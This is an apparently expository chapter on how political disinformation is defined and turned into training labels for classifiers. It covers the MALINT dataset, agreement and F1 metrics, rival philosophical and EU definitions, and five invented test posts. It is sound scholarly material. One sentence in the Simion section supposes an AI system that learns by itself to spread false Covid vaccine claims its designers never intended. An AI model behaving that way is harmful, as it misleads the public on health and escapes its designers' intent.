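# Defining Political Disinformation for Machine Classification

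## How political posts become training labels

Political disinformation usually means false or misleading political content that someone spreads to deceive. Social media companies and researchers use computer programs to look for it because people post far more each day than human moderators can read. Most of these programs are classifiers, which take a text, sometimes with an image or data on who shared it, and assign it a category such as "disinformation" or "credible". Depending on its policy, a platform may then remove the post, flag it, show it to fewer people or pass it to a human fact-checker.

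A classifier learns to repeat the decisions people made when they sorted its training examples. A label is the category that a person, list or program assigns to an item. A label scheme is the set of categories and the written rules for applying them. Developers use the term ground truth for the labels they treat as correct when they train or score a model, whether or not those labels are right.

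### Three words and a history

The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* report, which Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote in 2017, separates three kinds of content by falseness and harm. Misinformation is false information that someone shares without meaning harm. Disinformation is false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. Malinformation is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private material public. The report avoids the phrase "fake news" as too crude and politicised.

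Zeng and Brennen (2023), in *Misinformation*, describe two uses of the term. One limits misinformation to honest mistakes, so nothing can be both misinformation and disinformation. The other ignores motive, which makes disinformation a subset of misinformation. Zeng and Brennen think the second use suits most empirical research better, since researchers can seldom establish why somebody posted a falsehood. From here on, "misinformation" means false or misleading content, whatever the motive. The definition of disinformation is also disputed.

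The word "misinformation" came to politics late. In *False memories to fake news*, Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026) found it in the academic literature of the 1950s, mostly in medicine and public health, where authors worried about food quackery. It then took on a technical meaning in memory research. In a 1974 experiment, which Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) recount in *The history of an idea*, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and others how fast they were going when they "smashed into" each other. People who heard "smashed" gave higher estimates and, a week later, were more likely to remember broken glass, though there had been none. By the late 1980s psychologists called this the misinformation effect.

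After 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first election, the word "misinformation" moved from memory research into a new field. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues counted 118 papers with the word in their catalogue data in 2011 and 3,380 in 2023, most of the later ones about social media, fake news and the pandemic. They argue that the new field took from memory research its picture of an individual who meets a false statement and comes to believe it. This is hard to prove from their data, in which few of the newer papers cite the older ones, though a database built on a single keyword would miss many citations. Researchers who label political posts have to work out what is false without a record to check against, whereas memory experimenters already knew, for example, that the film they had shown contained no broken glass.

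### Five test posts

The difficulties are easier to see in particular cases. All five posts below are invented.

- **A.** "Poll workers printed 40,000 ballots overnight and marked them for the governor." Somebody made this up; no one forged any ballots.
- **B.** "Murders rose 50 per cent under this mayor." This is true. They went from two to three.
- **C.** "The government has sold out the country."
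- **D.** A satirical website's story about a minister who wants to tax daylight, which a user has reposted as a screenshot with the site's name cropped out.
- **E.** An accurate story about a minister who took bribes, which a covert, state-run network of accounts is pushing.

The unit being labelled can be a single claim, a whole article, an account or a publisher, and the choice can determine the label. A labeller who checks the claim in the bribery post (E) finds that it is true, but one who investigates the accounts behind it finds a covert operation. The daylight-tax story (D) is false as a claim, but its original publisher is a humour site, which does not deceive readers who know what it is. Labelling publishers takes far less work than the other options because one decision covers thousands of articles, so many datasets rely on lists of unreliable sites.

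### From a definition to a detector

MALINT, a collection of 1,600 English news articles, shows unusually well how a definition becomes a score. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) published their guidelines and the labels from every stage.

They began with a definition from an expert group set up by the European Commission. It defines disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading information designed and promoted "to intentionally cause public harm or for profit".

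Fact-checkers with at least three years' experience turned this definition into labelling rules. The labeller reads the whole article. If it gives only factual information, the label is "credible" and no further checks are needed. If the information is unreliable and misleads readers, the label is "disinformation". If nobody can verify the content, the label is "hard to say". An opinion or an unproven theory does not count as disinformation unless its author means to mislead. The fact-checkers admit that a labeller can usually only guess at motive, so their working assumption is that any false or manipulative information counts as disinformation. This drops the definition's requirement of intent. A developer who read only the definition would suppose that the labellers had found evidence of motive in 584 articles, but they had found only falsehood or manipulation.

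The articles came from about 50 websites, which experts had rated as reliable, unreliable or mixed. The team hid these ratings from the labellers so that a site's reputation would not influence an article's label. Labellers went through training and practice rounds, and the team discarded the practice labels. Two people, one of them a supervisor, then labelled each article independently, and they agreed on 85.31% of the articles. The supervisor made a further pass, discussed the disagreements and could call in a senior fact-checker. Articles the team still disagreed on were labelled "hard to say" and excluded from the experiments, leaving 1,016 credible articles and 584 of disinformation. This gives a model cleaner examples to learn from, but it also makes the test easier than real use, since a detector on a live platform will encounter articles that the experts could not settle.

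Modzelewski and colleagues split the collection into 770 articles for training, 330 for choosing settings and 500 for the final test. They trained seven small language models to recognise five malicious goals that labellers had marked in the disinformation articles, such as undermining trust in public institutions. During training, a model converts each text into numbers, computes a probability for each category, compares the result with the human label and adjusts its internal weights to reduce the gap. The models received at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per article, roughly the first fifth of an average text of 963 words, while the labellers had read to the end. If the reason for a label appears only in the last paragraph, a model like this can match the label only through cues near the start that happen to accompany it.

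Instead of training a large language model for the task, a developer can describe the task in a prompt. Five models from 2024 and 2025, since superseded, had F1 scores (explained below) between 0.78 and 0.84 on MALINT when given a plain instruction to detect disinformation. In this set-up, human labels serve only to score the model's answers.

Short posts need more categories than articles do. For *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) used posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Professional fact-checkers had sorted the posts into nine categories after pilot tests. The researchers also set motive aside, reasoning that content alone rarely reveals it. Their "mis/disinformation" category covers posts that state or clearly imply a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public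 harm. "Borderline" covers posts that feed a misleading narrative without necessarily containing an outright falsehood, and "unverifiable" includes opinion.

The forged-ballots post (A) would clearly be labeled "mis/disinformation", and the "sold out the country" post (C) probably "unverifiable". The murder post (B) is harder to label because it misleads, which points to "mis/disinformation", but contains no falsehood, which points to "borderline". Two careful fact-checkers could label it differently, and this would affect the published figures. Amarasinghe and colleagues mainly measure how common misinformation is by dividing the number of "mis/disinformation" posts by the total number of "mis/disinformation", "credible" and "unverifiable" posts. This calculation leaves out "borderline" posts.

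### How far two labellers agree

If two trained people who apply the same rules to the same posts often disagree, either the rules or the concept is unclear. Researchers therefore report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent labellers give the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of labels that match, but this overstates how consistent the labelling is, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

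Suppose two labellers sort 100 posts, with these results:

| | Labeller 2: disinformation | Labeller 2: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1: disinformation | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Labeller 1: not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 posts, so raw agreement is 0.80. Each of them used the label "disinformation" 30 times. Two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would both say "disinformation" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of posts and both say "not" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

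kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The same is true of Krippendorff's alpha, which also works with more than two labellers and with missing labels. MALINT's 85.31% is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. If both labellers had used "disinformation" as often as it appears in the final labels, chance agreement would be about 54% and kappa about 0.68, which is respectable but much less striking.

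Kappa can be very low when a category is rare, even if raw agreement is high. Suppose raw agreement is still 0.80, but the two labellers agree on only 2 disinformation posts and 78 others, and each labels 10 posts as disinformation that the other does not. Chance agreement is then 0.79, and kappa is about 0.05. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), which covers the labelling of disinformation narratives in claims about climate, warns that kappa and alpha can be misleadingly low in such cases, and adds a measure called positive agreement. This is twice the number of items that both labellers put in the category, divided by the sum of the two labellers' counts for it. It is 40/60, or 0.67, in the first example and 4/24, or 0.17, in the rare-label example. The low kappa therefore seems reasonable in the rare-label example, where the labellers agreed on only 2 of the 22 posts that either of them flagged.

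Overall agreement can also be high when agreement on particular labels is low. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, kappa across all labels ranged from 0.747 to 0.819 for the six pairs of labellers, but positive agreement on the most frequent disinformation labels was only 0.57 to 0.59.

Such disagreement can change estimates of how common misinformation is. In the four-country study, a junior fact-checker labelled every post, a senior colleague independently labelled a fifth of them, and the two then settled their differences. When Amarasinghe and colleagues used the pattern of changes in that fifth to adjust the remaining posts, their estimate of misinformation in French rose from 17.5% to 19.7%, while the Spanish estimate stayed at 5.0%.

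### What a test score measures

Developers test a trained model by running it on posts it has not seen and comparing its output with the labels. If 30 of 100 test posts are labelled "disinformation" and a detector flags 25 posts, 20 of them among the 30, its precision is the share of flagged posts whose label matches, 20/25, or 0.80. Its recall is the share of labelled posts that it flagged, 20/30, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73. A harmonic mean lies nearer to the lower of its two values. On these 100 posts, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.46, because its recall would be perfect but its precision would be 0.30. Flagging a single post, correctly, would give perfect precision and an F1 of 0.06.

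Whether false alarms or misses are worse depends on how the classifier is used. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, suggest that a fully automatic system needs high precision because nobody will catch its false alarms, whereas a system that flags posts for human moderators can trade precision for recall.

Their study followed a detection project at the University of Bristol for about eight months. One of its datasets shows why accuracy, the share of all items that a model gets right, is a poor guide. About 95% of the claims were labelled "misinformation", because fact-checkers spend most of their time on falsehoods. A program that answered "misinformation" every time would be 95% accurate. Its F1 would be 0.97 for misinformation and zero for factual claims. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the two,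 would be only 0.49, reflecting the program's failure to identify any factual claims.

All these scores compare two sets of labels, as the agreement measures do. F1 is calculated in the same way as positive agreement, with the model in place of one labeller and the ground truth in place of the other. If one labeller in the kappa example were treated as the model and the other as the ground truth, the F1 score would be 0.67. As Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out, 100% accuracy on fact-checkers' labels means only that the model predicted every label the fact-checkers gave. The developers in the Bristol project had put the fact-checkers' verdict "half true" under "misinformation", so a model with a perfect score would have called half-true claims misinformation.

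Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, found that a model can be marked wrong when its reasoning is valid. They gave a GPT-4 model from early 2024 a web search tool, ran it on existing collections of claims, and had two experts read its reasoning. In LIAR-New, a set of statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, the experts reviewed 100 answers that disagreed with the label. They judged the model's reasoning valid in 55 of them and invalid in 30. In one case PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it appeared in a fake video, but the dataset included only the words of the statement, which were true on their own. Among 100 answers that matched the label, the experts found invalid reasoning in only one. For these data, the score therefore understated the model's performance. Much stronger models have since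 replaced it, but a better model would still be scored against the same labels, on statements stripped of their context.

Some claims are too ambiguous to have a correct label. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. Eight experts reviewed 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and each found that at least half could not be assessed without searching for further evidence. A model that scores well on such claims without searching has probably learned a pattern in how the dataset was built. In one collection of tweets, for example, nearly every post that named a politician was labeled "false", with Trump the main exception.

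Re-marking a model's answers by hand doesn't easily solve the problems with the labels, either. The two experts who reviewed the LIAR-New answers agreed only 60% of the time on whether the model's reasoning was valid, before they discussed their differences.

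## Rival definitions of disinformation

MALINT's fact-checkers started from a definition that required intent and then labelled articles without requiring it. They could do so because the word "disinformation" combines several conditions, and the people who define it disagree about which ones are essential. One condition is that the content is false. Another is that it is likely to mislead its audience, which a true statement can also do. Many definitions also require that somebody intends the content to deceive or that deceiving people is its function. Some require harm, whether intended or merely possible.

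The forged-ballots post (A) meets all four conditions if its author wanted to fool people and if lost trust in an election counts as harm. Each of the other test posts fails, or may fail, at least one condition, so its label depends on which conditions the definition includes.

### Accounts that begin with falsity

Philosophers usually test a definition by looking for counterexamples. A definition is too broad if it includes things that competent speakers would not call disinformation, and too narrow if it excludes things that they would. *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis 2015) tests the leading accounts against fourteen kinds of case, seven that Fallis considers clearly disinformation and seven that Fallis considers clearly not. The method relies on shared intuitions about a word that, as Fallis admits, was only about fifty years old at the time. Intuitions about common cases therefore deserve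 more weight than intuitions about strange ones.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, offered three definitions over fifteen years. In 1996 he wrote that disinformation arises whenever the process of information is "defective". Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Fake News!*, note that Floridi's examples were propaganda, missing facts and censorship. These examples suggest a purpose, but the definition does not require one. Fallis's counterexample is the *Chicago Tribune* headline "Dewey Defeats Truman", printed after the 1948 presidential election. Many people in Chicago probably believed for a morning that Thomas Dewey had won. The process was defective, so the definition counts the headline as disinformation, but the editors had made an honest mistake and gained nothing from their readers' false belief.

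Floridi's 2005 version handles that case by requiring that the content be false and that its source know this. But this definition also covers jokes and sarcasm, as well as maps that draw roads far wider than their true scale so that readers can see them. It also covers satire, such as the *Onion* headline "Al Gore Places Infant Son in Rocket to Escape Dying Planet". The newspaper's editors knew the story was false, but they expected their readers to know it too.

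James Fetzer, writing in 2004, compared disinformation to lying, in which a speaker makes a statement he believes to be false in order to mislead. This excludes jokes, but Fallis finds it both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because it includes lies that turn out to be true. Suppose the police ask a man where his friend is hiding. The man thinks the friend is with cousins outside the city, so he says "in the cemetery" to mislead them, but the friend has in fact hidden there without telling him. The man has lied, but nobody has been misled, and a fact-checker would have to rate his statement true. The definition is too narrow because it covers only statements, while disinformation can also be an image. In the 2004 presidential campaign, people circulated a photograph that seemed to show John Kerry sharing a stage with Jane Fonda at a rally against the Vietnam War, but somebody had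 made it by joining two pictures from separate events.

In 2011 Floridi settled on defining disinformation as false content that somebody purposely conveys to mislead. Dictionaries give similar definitions, as do many researchers who build detection systems. This definition covers doctored images and excludes the cemetery lie, but Fallis still objects to it. A child who posts "Paul Krugman has cooties!" on the economist's blog hopes to mislead its readers but will not fool any of them. More seriously, people can deceive without saying anything false. When pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, he truthfully answered, "Not far away." A television commercial for an insecticide showed it beating a rival brand on real cockroaches, which the makers had bred to resist the rival's poison. Politicians who cite only favourable facts deceive in a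 similar way.

Floridi replied that such precision had little point. Someone ordering steel rails to join two cities needs the distance to the nearest metre, and Fallis's cases "concern centimetres". Fallis answers that misleading images and misleading truths are common and dangerous. They may even be more common than outright lies, because a deceiver who sticks to the truth is harder to catch and loses less reputation if caught. For labelling political posts, Fallis has the stronger argument. The murder post (B) is ordinary campaign rhetoric, and a definition that requires falsity excludes it whether or not it deceives anyone.

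### Intention or function

If true statements can qualify, something other than falsity has to separate disinformation from honest error. In 2009, Fallis proposed that disinformation is misleading information whose source intends it to mislead, or at least foresees that it will. Including foresight makes the definition too broad, because it can cover satire. Iran's state-run news agency once reported, as fact, an *Onion* story about a Gallup poll in which most rural white voters preferred Mahmoud Ahmadinejad to Barack Obama. The *Onion*'s editors know that some people take their stories as fact, so those stories would be disinformation under the 2009 definition.

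Dropping "foresees" fixes this but leaves out another group. Many people who spread conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Obama was not born in the United States, sincerely believe them, so they neither intend nor foresee that anyone will be misled. Fallis argues that it is still no accident that these claims mislead people, because some websites and media outlets attract an audience with them and so have a reason to keep repeating them.

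Fallis found a model for this in the philosopher Brian Skyrms's work on animal signals. Some birds and squirrels give alarm calls when there is no predator, which makes others of their species flee and leave food behind. The caller can benefit without understanding deception. Skyrms, following biologists, calls a signal deceptive if it is misinformation that systematically benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. This is too narrow as a definition of disinformation, because a kind lie about a friend's appearance does the friend no harm, and patients who lie to their doctors about diet or medication may harm only themselves.

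Fallis's final proposal combines the two ideas by defining disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading. A thing can get its function from design, as a chair does, or from evolution, as a heart does. A forged document has the function of misleading because its maker intended it to mislead. A conspiracy theory can acquire the same function if its promoters systematically profit from people's believing it. The *Onion* also gains readers from its false stories, but misleading is not their function, because readers come for the humor.

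Under this definition, the label depends on an item's history. Fallis compares being disinformation to being a genuine Van Gogh. An exact copy of *The Starry Night* would not be genuine, because Van Gogh did not paint it. Two posts with identical wording can therefore deserve different labels, but a program that reads only the wording must give them the same one. An item's label can also change over time. An *Onion* story would become disinformation if its editors began to defend it as accurate in the mainstream press, or perhaps if they saw that people believed the story and chose not to correct them.

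The function account faces two main objections. Weatherall and O'Connor point to worried parents who warn one another about vaccines. Most people would call these warnings misinformation, because the parents believe them and mean to help. But warnings from a trusted friend may be especially good at misleading people, and so might count as having that function. Harris (2023), in *Beyond Belief*, doubts that sincere conspiracy theorists belong in the category. Harris thinks we call conspiracy theories disinformation because people often use them to manipulate others, and that "misinformation" is the right word when nobody is doing that. Fallis also concedes that philosophers may never find a single notion of function that covers both chairs and hearts. The definition would then split into two, one about intention and one about benefit, and labellers would need to look for evidence of either.

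### Disinformation without false belief

All these accounts assume that disinformation works by giving people false beliefs. Harris's first counterexample is the Russian response to the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The Kremlin and media outlets linked to it put out several incompatible stories. In one, Ukrainian fighter jets attacked the airliner on American instructions; in another, NATO had been trying to hit Vladimir Putin's private jet. Someone who wanted the public to believe one story would have had good reason not to spread the others. Harris thinks the aim was to confuse viewers so that they would stop trusting any explanation, including the correct one.

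Fallis recognized that a political advertisement may fail to convince a voter that a candidate would dismantle Social Security, the American state pension system, but leave the voter too unsure to support that candidate. He suggested that the definition could cover content that prevents true beliefs as well as content that creates false ones. This small change would make the definition include the Flight 17 stories.

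Harris's second argument calls for a larger change. People do not act only on what they believe. Some visitors to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon cannot step onto it, even though they see it holding other people's weight. Harris argues that disinformation can also influence people without changing their beliefs. A politician hostile to immigration might keep repeating statistics on crimes by immigrants. Even if the figures are accurate and listeners draw no false conclusion from them, listeners may come to associate immigrants with crime. Harris cites experiments in which brief exposure to right-wing populist posters strengthened this association. Accusations so outrageous that hardly anyone believes them can damage a candidate in a similar way.

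Harris defines disinformation as content that somebody intends to use to manipulate an audience's behaviour. The manipulation works by giving people beliefs, or belief-like states, that they ought not to have, or by keeping them from ones they ought to have. The content can be entirely accurate.

The difficulty lies in the word "ought", because truth is the standard for beliefs but Harris admits that there is no settled standard for associations. "Some immigrants are criminals" is true and "all immigrants are criminals" is false, but a mental link between immigrants and criminals is equivalent to neither, so nobody can say which sentence to check. Harris relies on the intuition that this association is improper. Labellers with different politics are unlikely to share such intuitions, so they would probably disagree most on the posts where a reliable label matters most.

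### Simion's village journalist

The philosopher Mona Simion removes purpose from the definition as well. On Simion's account, content is disinformation in a given setting if communicating it there would, in normal conditions, tend to create or increase ignorance. The content can be true, and no one has to intend that effect.

Simion's central example is a trusted journalist on a village television station who is too easily impressed by scientific disagreement. The journalist reports that some scientists dispute climate change and the safety of vaccines, though the dissenters are very few. From then on, villagers hesitate whenever they hear experts say that vaccines are safe. The report is true, the journalist means well, and nobody benefits. Simion considers this a classic case of disinformation and thinks any definition that excludes it fails. In another of Simion's examples, an AI system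 learns by itself to spread false claims about Covid vaccines. Its designers never intended this and nobody benefits, so on Fallis's account the system has no function of misleading.

Simion also gives a more exact version in terms of probability. Take a statement *p* that is in fact true, such as "vaccines are safe", and a message *r*. The message is disinformation about *p* for an audience if

P(*p* given *r*) < P(*p*)

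where P is how probable *p* is on the evidence that the audience is in a position to know. Suppose the villagers' evidence makes it 95% likely that vaccines are safe, and the broadcast brings this down to 80%. The broadcast is then disinformation about vaccine safety. Since P measures the evidence within people's reach, and not how confident they feel, the broadcast also disinforms a villager who distrusted vaccines all along.

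Simion anticipates the objection that this definition is too broad. Suppose somebody correctly remarks that it is raining. A listener who knows that Mary dislikes rain now has less reason to think that she is out for a walk, though in fact she is. Under the definition, the remark was disinformation. Simion accepts this result and explains that it sounds absurd because nobody was talking about Mary, which makes the accusation irrelevant, though strictly true. Simion adds that people can disinform blamelessly, as they can do other bad things blamelessly, and that requiring intent would excuse those who sincerely spread doubt about climate science.

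This may make the definition philosophically defensible, but it also makes it very hard to use for labelling. Almost any true sentence lowers the probability of some other truth. To apply the formula, labellers would need to know which truths mattered in each conversation and what each audience already had reason to believe.

*Disinformation as weaponised ignorance* (2026) adds a case that is harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Accurate information about vaccines can make some hesitant readers more doubtful, so on Simion's account a correct and well-meant health leaflet would be disinformation for those readers. Simion could perhaps answer that such readers are not in "normal conditions", though this answer would depend heavily on how that phrase is interpreted. The paper proposes keeping Simion's test and adding Fallis's requirement that the content have a misleading function. The leaflet would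 then not count as disinformation, but neither would the village journalist's report, which also has no such function. That matters only if one agrees with Simion about the journalist. Harris, discussing the AI example, cannot see why it is disinformation rather than misinformation, and thinks the disagreement may come down to intuition.

### Separating the post from the act

El Mawas (2025), in *Information Hazards as Activity and Content*, argues that these disputes arise because one word covers both a piece of content, such as a post, and the act of spreading it, though only the person spreading it can have intentions. El Mawas suggests using "misinformation" for content that, in its setting, is very likely to get in the way of its audience's search for truth, and "disinformation" for the activity of spreading such content with the intention of getting in the way. On these definitions,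 the village journalist is spreading misinformation, because the report, though true, implies something false about the state of the science, and no further category is needed.

Weatherall and O'Connor reach a similar view. In their example, somebody says that sunspots are the main cause of climate change, knowing that this is false, and a listener believes it and passes it on. The claim is disinformation when the first person makes it and misinformation when the listener repeats it, so the label depends on both the content and the circumstances in which it is shared. Weatherall and O'Connor doubt that sharp definitions are the best approach here, and use "misinformation" as the general term, adding detail where a case needs it.

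Most datasets label content without recording who shared it and why. Under El Mawas's definitions, their "disinformation" labels can therefore mean only "misinformation". The MALINT fact-checkers reached the same conclusion in practice when they set intent aside.

### Harm in policy definitions

Philosophers mostly define disinformation without reference to harm, but policy documents mostly include it because governments need a reason to act on false statements. El Mawas observes that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, whose Council of Europe definition depends on intended harm, use the word "harm" 21 times without defining it. One of their examples is a fake article claiming that Saudi Arabia was funding Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign. El Mawas supposes that its author wanted only to help Macron's rival Marine Le Pen, or honestly believed that a Macron presidency would be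 bad for France, and in either case would have intended to do good.

This argument is not entirely convincing, because damaging Macron was the means of helping Le Pen, and people normally intend the means they choose. El Mawas's stronger, practical point is that people with different values disagree about what is harmful, so labellers who apply the Council of Europe's definition must decide what is harmful as well as guess at motive.

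The European Union has revised its definition several times. The European Commission's *Final report of the High Level Expert Group on Fake News*, published in March 2018, contains the version that MALINT started from. That definition requires either an intent to harm the public or a profit motive, so it covers a site owner who invents political stories purely for advertising money. The expert group leaves out defamation, hate speech and incitement to violence because other laws cover them. It also leaves out satire and parody, reasoning that they deliberately distort facts but do not mislead, though the Iranian news agency's mistake shows that they sometimes do.

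Later that year the large platforms signed the EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation. The Code covers "verifiably false or misleading information" that people create, present and disseminate for economic gain or to deceive the public, and that could cause public harm, such as a threat to democratic processes or to citizens' health. The expert group had required an intention to harm unless there was a profit motive, but under the Code harm need only be possible. This harm condition is easier to apply, because a labeller can estimate whether a false claim about polling stations might keep people from voting without knowing who wrote it.

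The Code excludes misleading advertising, reporting errors, satire and parody, and "clearly identified partisan news and commentary". EU law uses the term "misleading advertising" for commercial advertisements. A separate part of the Code covers political advertisements, which platforms promise to make transparent. The last exclusion does not cover partisan commentary that hides its allegiance, so a labeller may have to find out who is behind an opinion column before deciding whether the definition can apply to it.

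The 2020 European Democracy Action Plan widened the range of purposes that count. The European Commission's *Find out more about recent measures to strengthen the Code of Practice* quotes the plan's wording, which covers false or misleading content that people spread with "an intention to deceive or secure economic or political gain" and that may cause public harm. Read literally, this no longer requires an intention to deceive. A candidate who repeats a misleading statistic to win votes, sincerely believing it, would meet the definition if the statistic may cause public harm. Few people would call that candidate a disinformer, and the drafters probably did not intend to include such cases.

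The signatories strengthened the Code in 2022 and kept the exclusions. In February 2025, according to the European Commission's *2022 Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*, the Commission endorsed making it a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. This took effect on 1 July 2025, according to *The Code*, a web page that presents the Code's 43 commitments.

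The more strictly people apply a harm condition, the more it excludes. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary et al., 2026) examined 112 items that involved or might have involved AI and that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, had investigated between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers judged that 94 of them gave people a substantially false or misleading understanding, but that only 46 had substantial potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as vigilante violence, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had little or none. Among those, 17 made a claim that was only slightly inaccurate, 19 were on trivial topics, and for 24 there was evidence that too few people had believed the claim for it to have such effects. A strict harm condition would thus have excluded more than half of the items, although professional fact-checkers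 had thought them all worth checking.

### What the laws require

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) surveys 409 laws, bills, codes and policies on false or harmful online information from 1995 to 2025, of which 282 were in force. It sorts them by what they regulate rather than the terms they use, which is useful because many never use the word "disinformation".

Intent matters less in these measures than in most of the definitions above. By 2025, 185 of them applied to people who knowingly share false information, and 69 applied to people who share it unintentionally or carelessly. Someone who forwards the forged-ballots post (A) in good faith could be liable under the latter. Knowing that something is false also differs from meaning to deceive, as Floridi's 2005 definition showed, so Abbas and colleagues keep the two separate.

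Laws on disinformation have come to emphasize harm more. Earlier laws often banned "false information" in general, while more recent ones tend to name a particular interest or technology. The share of new measures with provisions on elections rose from 9% in 2020–2022 to 31% in 2023–2025. Broad bans still exist, though some have failed in court. Mongolia's Constitutional Court, for example, struck down the country's criminal provision on false information in November 2025. About a quarter of all the measures give an official body the power to decide what is true, and disputes over that power are about who may apply a definition.

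No worldwide count exists of how the laws treat satire. Some expressly protect it, along with quotation, public-interest reporting and honest mistakes, while others leave it to general guarantees of free expression. Abbas and colleagues warn against treating these as equivalent, since the effect of a general guarantee depends on how courts interpret and enforce it. They do not count protections for opinion either. A law limited to false statements protects opinion indirectly, but only if its enforcers agree on which statements are opinions.

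A 2024 Singapore law bans online election advertising that contains realistic but false representations of candidates. A labeller applying it would have to decide whether a video really shows the candidate, but not whether what the candidate appears to say is true, or whether the video misleads voters or does any damage.

### The definitions compared

The table compares the main definitions on the four conditions. "Either" means the content may be false, misleading, or both.

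| Definition | False? | Misleading? | Purpose? | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi, 1996 | No | No | No | No |
| Fetzer, 2004 | Speaker believes it false | No | Intent to mislead | No |
| Floridi, 2005 | Yes | No | Source knows it is false | No |
| Floridi, 2011 | Yes | No | Intent to mislead | No |
| Fallis, 2015 | No | Yes | Intent that it mislead, or systematic benefit from misleading | No |
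| Harris, 2023 | No | No | Intent to manipulate behaviour | No |
| Simion, 2023 | No | No, but it must tend to create ignorance | No | No |
| El Mawas, 2025 (disinformation as an act) | No | Must be likely to hinder the search for truth | Intent to hinder it | No |
| Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017 | Yes | No | Sharer knows it is false | Intended |
| European Commission expert group, 2018 | Either (or inaccurate) | Either | Intent to harm, or profit | Intended, unless for profit |
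| EU Code, 2018 | Either | Either | Intent to deceive, or economic gain | Possible |
| European Commission action plan, 2020 | Either | Either | Intent to deceive, or economic or political gain | Possible |

### What the text alone can settle

A reader cannot fully check any of the four conditions from a post's words alone. Falsity comes closest to being checkable, because the words show whether the post makes a claim that evidence could refute, and that evidence is often public. Two labellers and a model with a search tool can therefore consult the same records.

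Whether a post counts as misleading depends on a fact that it leaves out, what its audience already knows, and how many people it must mislead. Fallis does not specify that number. According to a source that Fallis cites, American courts usually find a commercial advertisement deceptive if it conveys a false claim to at least 15% of its target audience, which takes a survey to establish.

Purpose is the element least evident from the text. Evidence of it comes mainly from who made the item, who pays for it and what else they have published. The wording may offer faint clues. Fallis mentions research in which liars used first-person pronouns somewhat less often than truthful people, but such a tendency cannot establish that the author of a particular post was lying. Readers can guess at harm from the topic, for example that a false claim about voting is more dangerous than one about a celebrity's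 holiday. Such guesses are limited, because nothing in the wording of the 24 items that too few people believed could have revealed how the public would respond.

A classifier trained on text alone can do quite well when a post's wording is a good clue to whether outside evidence supports it, as it may be in a clumsy hoax, but it will do badly when true and false posts read alike.

### The test posts under two definitions

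The EU Code of 2018 defines disinformation by conditions on truth, purpose and harm, while Simion defines it only by its effect on what people are in a position to know.

The forged-ballots post (A) is disinformation under both definitions if its author published it to deceive. If a voter who believes the post copies it word for word, the copy is still disinformation under Simion's account. Under the Code, the copy's status is doubtful because the voter neither intends to deceive nor expects to earn anything, and the label would depend on whether one judges the voter's act or the original author's.

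The murder post (B) is "misleading" in the Code's sense and might do public harm if it distorts an election. The Code also requires a particular purpose, which is not evident from the post, and its exclusion for partisan material would probably apply if the mayor's opponents published the post openly as campaign commentary. On Simion's account, the post is disinformation only for readers who do not know that the number of murders rose from two to three, because it weakens their grounds for the true belief that the town is still fairly safe.

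Under the Code, "The government has sold out the country" (C) is not disinformation, because nobody could verify it. Under Simion's account, its status is unclear until somebody names a true proposition that the post makes less probable. If the post refers to a trade treaty with good terms, and readers trust its author, it might qualify. If it is another insult from a familiar critic, it probably gives readers no new evidence.

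The original daylight-tax story (D) is satire, which the Code excludes. The cropped screenshot is no longer labelled as satire, so the Code covers it if the user removed the site's name to fool people, but not if they did it to fit the picture on a phone screen. Simion's account counts the cropped version as disinformation whatever the user's intent, because it is likely to leave readers with a false belief about the minister.

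Neither definition easily covers the bribery story (E), because it is accurate, does not mislead readers about the minister, and adds to what they know. Readers are misled about its source, since they think ordinary citizens are sharing it when a state is. Fallis considers a similar case, an accurate map of South America drawn to look like a seventeenth-century European one, so that people will think Europeans knew of Machu Picchu by then. Fallis's definition counts the map as disinformation, though Fallis is willing to restrict the term to items whose content misleads. Under that restriction, the bribery story is not disinformation, and a labeller who wanted to record the covert network would need a definition based on how accounts behave.

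## Fact-checkers' verdicts as labels for falsehood

Outside evidence can settle falsity better than it can the other three conditions, and some journalists already check statements for falsity as their job. A published fact-check pairs a statement with a verdict, so a developer can use the verdict as a claim-level label, a label for a single statement that somebody has examined. This takes much less work than labelling from scratch, which is what MALINT's team did.

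### From a published fact-check to a label

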